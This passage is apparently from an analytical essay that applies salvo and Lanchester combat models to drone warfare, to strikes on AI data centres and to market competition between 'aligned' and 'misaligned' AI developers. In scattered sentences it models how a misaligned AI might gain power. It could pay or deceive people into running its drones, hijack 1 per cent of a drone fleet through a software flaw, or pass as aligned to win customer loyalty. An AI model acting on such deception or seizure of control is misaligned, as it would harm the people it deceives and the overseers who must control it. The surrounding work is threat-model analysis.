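The war in Ukraine provides far more data on salvos, most of them fired at targets on land. *The New Salvo War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers 157 large Russian waves of drones and missiles from September 2022 onwards. The average wave grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025. By then Russia was launching more than 5,000 Shahed attack drones a month, and their hit rate had risen from below 10 per cent to about 20 per cent.

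Those figures suggest that a wave three times as large scored about six times as many hits. The salvo model also predicts that hits rise faster than wave size, but the increase would have been much larger against a fixed defence. If Ukraine could stop at most 90 weapons per wave, a wave of 300 would have scored 210 hits, not about 60. Ukraine's defences must have grown along with the attacks, or many of the extra drones failed for other reasons. The calculation is rough because the waves include missiles, while the hit rates are for Shaheds only.

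CSIS attributes the higher hit rate to better tactics as well as numbers. Drones arrive on overlapping paths at staggered times, and some fly higher to exploit gaps in radar cover. Russia also mixes drones with cruise and ballistic missiles, so Ukrainian commanders have to divide their limited interceptors among several kinds of threat.

How a defender assigns its interceptors can matter as much as how many it has. Hong (2026) proves in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that when all interceptors launch at once against identical threats, the best plan is to spread them as evenly as possible. Suppose 10 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, face 10 drones. With one interceptor assigned to each drone, an average of 2 drones get through, compared with 4.3 if each interceptor picks a drone at random. AI systems that coordinated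 the defence well could therefore halve the damage without more interceptors, although a wave of mixed threats is a harder problem than the one Hong solved.

Defenders can also jam drones. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations*, an analysis for a maritime security forum, counts jamming as defensive power in the salvo equations, along with decoys and anti-aircraft missiles. An interceptor stops one drone, but a jammer can affect every drone in range that depends on the same radio link. Suppose jamming stops 60 per cent of a wave and interceptors then stop another 90 drones. Then 30 drones get through from a wave of 300, and 150 from a wave of 600. If the attacker evaded the jamming, 210 drones from a wave of 300 would get through.

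Attackers are already looking for ways to rely less on radio links. Erik Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, describes drones controlled through fibre-optic cables and cheap drones that use AI to steer themselves in the last part of an attack. Most of the heavier computing still happens on the ground because drone batteries are too weak. He estimates that a drone carrying an Nvidia H100 and a spare battery could run the chip for only about ten seconds. So a side with a large lead in data-centre compute may be unable to use much of it at the front if the enemy can cut the link to its drones.

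Near the front line, small drones now do most of the damage. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones contribute to as many as 80 per cent of hits on Russian targets. Lecture slides by Hammes, in *Changing Character of Warfare*, put Russia's killed and wounded in March 2026 at 35,000 and attribute 96 per cent of them to drones. The slides also list 819,737 confirmed Ukrainian drone hits in 2025. These figures deserve some caution, since the RAF's claims in 1940 were badly wrong. They show how important drones are, but testing the square law would require the numbers and losses of both sides in many separate fights.

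Erik Davis argues that Lanchester's and Hughes's models both apply, in different places. Within range of the enemy's drones, a large group of soldiers attracts more attacks, so forces have to spread out. They can concentrate for an assault only after they have suppressed the drones. Larger numbers would then be less of an advantage while forces approach a fight than during it.

### Data centres as targets

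Data centres are large and fixed in place, so they cannot spread out when drones approach. Their power lines and cooling equipment also make them easy to see.

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck several Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Six months later, AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one of its three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in the Emirates. The March drones may not have caused all the lasting damage, because Iran also claimed a cruise missile attack in July on what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (*Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in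 Bahrain*, TechSpot, 2026).

Most customers restored their systems elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. AI instances could also resume elsewhere if their developer had spare hardware in another region. But the attack would reduce the number of instances the developer's hardware could run, and AWS was still replacing equipment after six months.

AI compute is concentrated in a few companies. The five in Epoch AI's estimates used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a one-gigawatt data centre could hold about 700,000, and nine such sites could hold them all. The companies actually use more sites, many of them smaller, but an attacker would still have far fewer targets than there are AI instances.

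An attack on those data centres would resemble a salvo more than steady attrition, because one successful strike could stop thousands of instances at once. Strikes too small to overwhelm the defences might achieve nothing, while slightly larger ones might stop a whole site. Data centres also don't shoot back, so running more instances in one doesn't increase the attacker's losses.

Suppose the aligned side's 600 instances run in three data centres, each with 8 interceptors that never miss, and two hits put a data centre out of action. If an attacker fires 24 missiles, 8 at each site, the interceptors stop them all. If it fires 30, a quarter more, it can send 10 to each site. Two then get through at each, and all 600 instances stop.

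The same instances would be safer in 30 small sites. Suppose 24 of those sites have one interceptor each, the other 6 have none, and a single hit stops any site. With 30 missiles, the attacker can fire one at each undefended site and two at each of 12 defended ones. This stops 18 sites, and the 240 instances at the other 12 survive. A developer could spread out running instances this way, but training a new frontier model across many sites is much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

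Defenders can also make each site harder to hit or disable. In April 2024, Iran launched a large salvo of drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Israel, and the United States and its allies helped to blunt it with layered defences (FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025)). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. Building underground would add what Hughes called staying power, although the site would still need electricity and cooling from outside.

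Hughes counted ships put out of action instead of ships sunk, because sinking a ship takes two to four times as many hits. A data centre may likewise stop working when it loses power, long before an attacker destroys its chips.

Physical attacks can't single out one customer's software. If aligned and misaligned instances run on rented machines in the same building, a missile strike stops both. An operator who could shut down only the misaligned instances would have little reason to prefer a strike.

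### Drones, factories and people

The side with more compute does not necessarily have more weapons. AI can help plan attacks. In its war on Iran, the US military used AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and prepare strikes, and it hit more than 13,000 targets (Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026)). The strikes still needed aircraft, missiles and crews.

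Drone production does not follow compute either. The five companies in Epoch AI's estimates are all American, but the United States reported buying only 50,000 drones in 2025 and plans to buy another 200,000 in 2027, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense*. China has a programme to field a million small military drones by 2026. Ukraine has the world's 57th largest economy but can build four million drones a year by Erik Davis's figures, 80 times as many as the United States bought in 2025.

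Closing such a gap would take more than money. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think large numbers of cheap, expendable drones could help the United States defeat a larger force, but only if the military also changes its training, organisation, facilities and culture. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI.

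A misaligned AI system without human allies would face all these problems and, more basically, would need people to load its drones, repair its launchers and keep the power on. It might pay people to do this work or deceive them into it, and it would need fewer people if its factories were highly automated. An aligned side that worked with existing governments would have armies and arms factories from the start, even if it had less compute.

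The misaligned side may be able to get a drone force most quickly by stealing one. Hammes expects the war in Ukraine to involve more than 10 million drones in 2026. An attacker who used a software flaw to take control of 1 per cent of a fleet that size would gain 100,000 drones, twice as many as the United States bought in 2025.

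## Economic rivalry: market share and Lanchester strategy in business

A side can also weaken its rival by winning over the customers who pay for the rival's machines. Business writers have applied Lanchester's laws to market competition since the 1950s. In Japan, consultants turned the laws into advice for sales managers, while academic researchers separately used them to build a model of advertising.

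### From convoys to sales districts

Analysts in the Second World War used simple arithmetic to compare tactics. They found that adding escorts to a convoy improved the exchange ratio because the Germans sank fewer merchant ships and lost more U-boats in each attack. They also calculated that a hundred flights to protect threatened convoys saved about 30 ships, while a hundred to bomb U-boat bases saved about one.

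After the war, some of these analysts took their methods into industry. One of them, Kimball (1957), wrote in *Some Industrial Applications of Military Operations Research Methods* that in retrospect it was "not entirely obvious" that military and industrial problems were similar enough. He pointed in particular to differences in how to measure success. A navy can count the ships it saves, but a company may want profit, market share or survival, and a plan that helps with one can hurt another.

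In June 1957, Fry (1957) told the founding meeting of Japan's operations research society that war games might have many uses in industry, and that several prominent Japanese firms were already trying them. According to Culttt's *The New Lanchester Military Strategy for Startups* (2012), Nobuo Taoka brought Lanchester's ideas into Japanese business in the 1960s and tied them to market share. "Lanchester strategy" still has a following in Japan. Masafumi Fukunaga, a consultant who teaches it and a director of Japan's Lanchester Association, says people call it the bible of competitive and sales strategy.

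Fukunaga's lessons for small firms, published by the regional research institute ぶぎん地域経済研究所, are based on Lanchester's two laws. A small firm is at a severe disadvantage under the square law, so it should look for contests that resemble duels, offer something its rivals lack, and concentrate its effort. A large firm has the advantage under either law but gains more under the square law, so it should compete broadly and match whatever its smaller rivals do. Fukunaga's example is Matsushita, the company that became Panasonic, whose habit of copying competitors inspired a pun on its name (*maneshita* means "copied").

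The air-power history blog Airminded quotes a retailer who followed the advice for small firms. Katsuro Ogino's company, Victoria, sold skis in Tokyo's Kanda district and was considering branches in Osaka and Sapporo. A consultant told him this would be suicidal, so he opened his fourth to seventh shops in Kanda too. Victoria ended up with about 60 per cent of ski sales there and perhaps 10 per cent nationwide.

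One success is weak evidence for the square law, and the blog's author found no justification for applying it to shops. Ogino's illustration doesn't follow the law either. He says that if 100 aircraft fought 10, the smaller force would lose about ten and the larger about two. Under the square law, the larger force would lose half an aircraft.

Whether a small firm should concentrate depends on how sales respond to effort. Suppose a firm with 60 salespeople puts 20 in each of three equal districts, and a rival has 40. If each firm's share of a district is proportional to its salespeople there, or to the square of that number, the rival gets these shares of the whole market:

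| Where the rival puts its 40 salespeople | Sales follow numbers | Sales follow numbers squared |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across three districts | 40 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 20 in each of two districts | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| All 40 in one district | 22 per cent | 27 per cent |

Concentration helps only in the second case, and only slightly, even though the larger firm never responds. A small firm might still prefer to dominate one district if that let it charge more or cut its costs, but this is a different argument from Lanchester's.

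### Where the share targets come from

Lanchester strategy also sets three targets for market share. A firm with about 26 per cent counts as strong, one with about 42 per cent has a stable lead, and one with about 74 per cent is beyond challenge. *Lanchester Strategy*, a set of personal notes on a Japanese video lecture, uses the 26 per cent line to separate strong firms from weak ones. Followers of the strategy credit the targets to the work of the American mathematician Bernard Koopman.

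The three numbers match a model from wartime operations research. In that model, each of two countries divides its forces into a tactical part, which fights the enemy's forces and protects its own factories, and a strategic part, which attacks the enemy's factories. If both sides choose the best division against a competent enemy, A's forces divide like this:

tactical part = (2gB − A)/3

strategic part = 2(2A − gB)/3

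Here g is the cube root of A's production divided by B's. If production is proportional to the size of each force, g is also the cube root of A/B. The tactical part then falls to zero when A/B equals 2 × (A/B)^(1/3), so A/B is 2^(3/2), or about 2.83. All three targets follow in this way:

- With 26.1 per cent of the total, A has no strategic part and can only defend itself.
- With 41.7 per cent, A's two parts are equal.
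- With 73.9 per cent, A has no tactical part and can put everything into attacking production.

The match is too close to be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the targets. The analysts who set out the model called it crude. Beyond the first and last of these points, the model gives one part of A's forces a negative size, an absurd result that the analysts blamed on their rough equations. So two of the three targets mark where the model breaks down. The third marks an equal division between two kinds of military force, and it is hard to see why that would make a shop with the same share of its market secure.

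The targets also put companies with similar shares in different categories. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 28 per cent of the five largest users' compute and Google DeepMind just under 26 per cent. If the targets applied to compute, OpenAI would count as strong and DeepMind as weak.

Japanese consultants used Lanchester's models to sort markets into types, from "monopoly" to "polyopoly", and believed that monopoly and "premium" markets were more stable than the rest. Campbell and Roberts (1986), in *Lanchester market structures*, tested this belief against a large database of businesses and found it was wrong. Markets seemed to move between types at random, with probabilities that depended only on their current type.

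### The advertising model

The academic model also goes back to Kimball, according to Huang, Leng and Liang (2012), in *Recent Developments in Dynamic Advertising Research*. Two firms divide a market, and each spends money to attract the other's customers. If m is the first firm's share, u₁ and u₂ are the two firms' spending, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the effectiveness of that spending, then

dm/dt = ρ₁u₁(1 − m) − ρ₂u₂m

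The first term is the customers the firm gains, and the second is those it loses. A firm with more customers has more to lose, as a larger force does under unaimed fire. But the attack comes from spending, which doesn't automatically fall when a firm loses customers.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses. Setting dm/dt to zero gives ρ₁u₁ = (ρ₁u₁ + ρ₂u₂)m, so the steady share is

ρ₁u₁ / (ρ₁u₁ + ρ₂u₂)

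Suppose an aligned side and a misaligned side compete for customers with equally effective spending, and the aligned side does 60 per cent of it. The aligned side's market share settles at 60 per cent, whatever it was at the start, and neither side is eliminated. If ρ₁u₁ is 0.06 a month and ρ₂u₂ is 0.04, an aligned side that began with 90 per cent of the market would have 75 per cent after seven months and keep falling towards 60.

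The result changes if each side's spending follows its share, as it might if both lived on their revenue. Let u₁ be m and u₂ be 1 − m. The equation becomes

dm/dt = (ρ₁ − ρ₂)m(1 − m)

This has the same form as the equation for machines captured by chance contact, so the more effective side gradually takes the whole market.

The difference matters if making a system safe also makes it less attractive to buyers. Suppose safety work makes the aligned side's spending 10 per cent less effective. With fixed budgets in the ratio 60:40, its steady share falls only from 60 per cent to 57. If spending follows share, with ρ₁ at 0.09 a month and ρ₂ at 0.1, the aligned side loses its majority after about three and a half years and falls to 10 per cent after nearly 22 years. This decline is slow for a fast-moving industry, and either side could close the 10 per cent gap in effectiveness long before then.

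### Tests on cola, cigarettes and cereal

Coca-Cola and Pepsi are a popular test case because they are close to a two-firm market. Chintagunta and Vilcassim (1992), in *An empirical investigation of advertising strategies in a dynamic duopoly*, fitted the Lanchester model to their rivalry from 1968 to 1981 and calculated the advertising budgets that would have maximised each firm's profit. Erickson (1992), in *Empirical Analysis of Closed-Loop Duopoly Advertising Strategies*, studied the same two firms and the brewers Anheuser-Busch and Miller. His results supported strategies that respond to current market share over plans fixed in advance. Comparing ways of spending within the model doesn't show that its equation for market share is right.

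Chalikias and Skordoulis (2016), in *Implementation of F.W. Lanchester’s combat model in a supply chain in duopoly*, applied Lanchester's combat equations to competition between Coca-Cola and Pepsi in Greece and judged the results "almost identical to the reality". A close fit may not show that a particular law is correct, since several different laws fitted the American figures from the Battle of Iwo Jima almost perfectly.

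Mesak and Darrat (1993) fitted a modified Lanchester model to cigarette sales and found signs that companies advertised too much. This may be because, in the model, doubling both firms' spending makes customers switch twice as often but leaves the steady-state market shares the same. *Planning Marketing-Mix Strategies in the Presence of Interaction Effects* found that advertising and promotions changed each other's effectiveness for five detergent brands, so a single fixed value of ρ for each would be misleading.

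The clearest test against a rival model went badly. Richards and Patterson, in *Strategic Interaction with Multiple Tools*, used breakfast cereal sales in Baltimore and Washington from 1996 to 1999. They compared a Lanchester model with one based on how consumers divide their spending between brands. For the three largest companies, the typical errors in predicted market share, in percentage points, were:

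| Company | Average share | Standard deviation of share | Error, Lanchester model | Error, consumer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Mills | 39.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Kellogg | 33.7 | 3.0 | 42.7 | 0.5 |
| Post | 15.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For General Mills, the Lanchester model did little better than guessing the average share every time. Its error for Kellogg was larger than Kellogg's whole share, which suggests that something went wrong in the fitting. The consumer model also had an advantage, since its inputs included how much cereal each company sold, which largely determines market share. Even so, Richards and Patterson have a good objection to the Lanchester model: companies affect market share only through what customers choose to buy. The choice of model also matters in practice, since product development reduced Kellogg's share in the Lanchester model but increased it in the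 consumer model.

### AI systems competing for customers

When an AI instance loses a customer, its developer can give it other work, or stop it and use the hardware for something else. Both sides can also grow at once. If the market doubles from 1,000 customers to 2,000 while the aligned side's share falls from 60 per cent to 50, the aligned side still grows from 600 customers to 1,000.

Huang and colleagues describe versions of the advertising model that allow for this growth. One separates spending that attracts customers to the whole industry from spending that takes them from a rival. An aligned developer that persuaded hospitals to trust AI would be attracting customers to the whole industry, and might help a misaligned competitor as much as itself. A scandal over one developer's system could also drive customers away from both developers.

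Another version adds product quality as a source of loyalty, because in the basic model a firm can attract its rival's customers but can't act to keep its own. Suppose the aligned side does only 40 per cent of the spending, but its customers trust it enough to halve the rate at which the misaligned side wins them over. The misaligned side's 60 per cent of spending then has the effect of 30, so the aligned side's steady share is 40/(40 + 30), or 57 per cent. But a misaligned system that passed as aligned would earn the same loyalty.

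None of these versions includes price, and Huang and colleagues found no Lanchester model that did. But a buyer who thinks two AI systems are equally good will probably choose the cheaper one.

Law can also change market shares far more abruptly than advertising can. If a regulator orders a model off the market, its share drops to zero at once, however much its developer spends. A court can freeze the developer's accounts or enforce a contract against it.

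Revenue also belongs to the developer, not the model. A misaligned model with 40 per cent of the market would make its developer rich, and the developer might spend the money on training a replacement. The model would gain power only if it influenced how the developer spent the money, or if it had its own accounts and hardware.

Revenue takes time to become compute, because new chips can take months to arrive. While chips are scarce, a developer with more revenue may have to outbid others for hardware or rent it from a cloud company. Existing hardware also delays the effect of a change in market share. Suppose the aligned side has 60 per cent of the hardware but only 40 per cent of the revenue, the total stock doubles every year, and each side buys new chips in proportion to its revenue. The aligned side's share of the hardware falls to 50 per cent after one year and 45 per cent after two.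 In a long economic contest, the split of revenue would be a better guide to the future than the split of compute.

### When a larger share would grow by itself

A lead in market share grows by itself only if the leader wins a larger share of new customers than it already holds. Suppose each side's pull on customers, ρu, is proportional to its market share raised to a power k. If k is 1, a 60:40 split stays the same. If k is below 1, the split moves towards 50:50, and if k is above 1, the larger side eventually takes the whole market.

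For AI, k depends on how much revenue market share brings, how much compute that revenue buys, how much the compute improves the product, and how many customers the better product attracts. The experiments on AI agents described earlier suggest that performance scales as compute raised to a power between 0.13 and 0.65. If every other step were proportional, k would fall in the same range and the larger side's lead would shrink.

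Fixed costs could reverse this. Suppose the two sides have revenues of 60 and 40, and each must spend 30 on training a model before it can spend on improving its service or attracting customers. They have 30 and 10 left, so a 3 to 2 lead in revenue becomes a 3 to 1 lead in what they can spend. Even if the pull on customers rises only as spending to the power 0.65, the larger side's pull is about twice the smaller side's, and its share starts to move from 60 per cent towards 67. By the time the split reaches 70:30, training takes all of the smaller side's revenue.

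Costs that fall with experience would have a similar effect. In 1976 the consulting firm BCG argued that a firm with a larger share therefore has lower costs. It also argued that a stable market has at most three significant competitors, with the largest no more than four times the size of the smallest. Leads can also last without growing. *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage* (Doraszelski and Markovich, 2007) models firms that advertise repeatedly and can enter or leave the market, and finds that differences between them can arise and persist.

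In AI, the larger side might also learn more from its users, or use its extra compute to speed up its own research. But investors can keep a smaller developer going through years of losses, and a leader that runs short of chips has to turn customers away. Many buyers will also want a second supplier in case the first fails. Competition authorities could also step in, although if the leader were the aligned side, breaking it up might help its misaligned rival.
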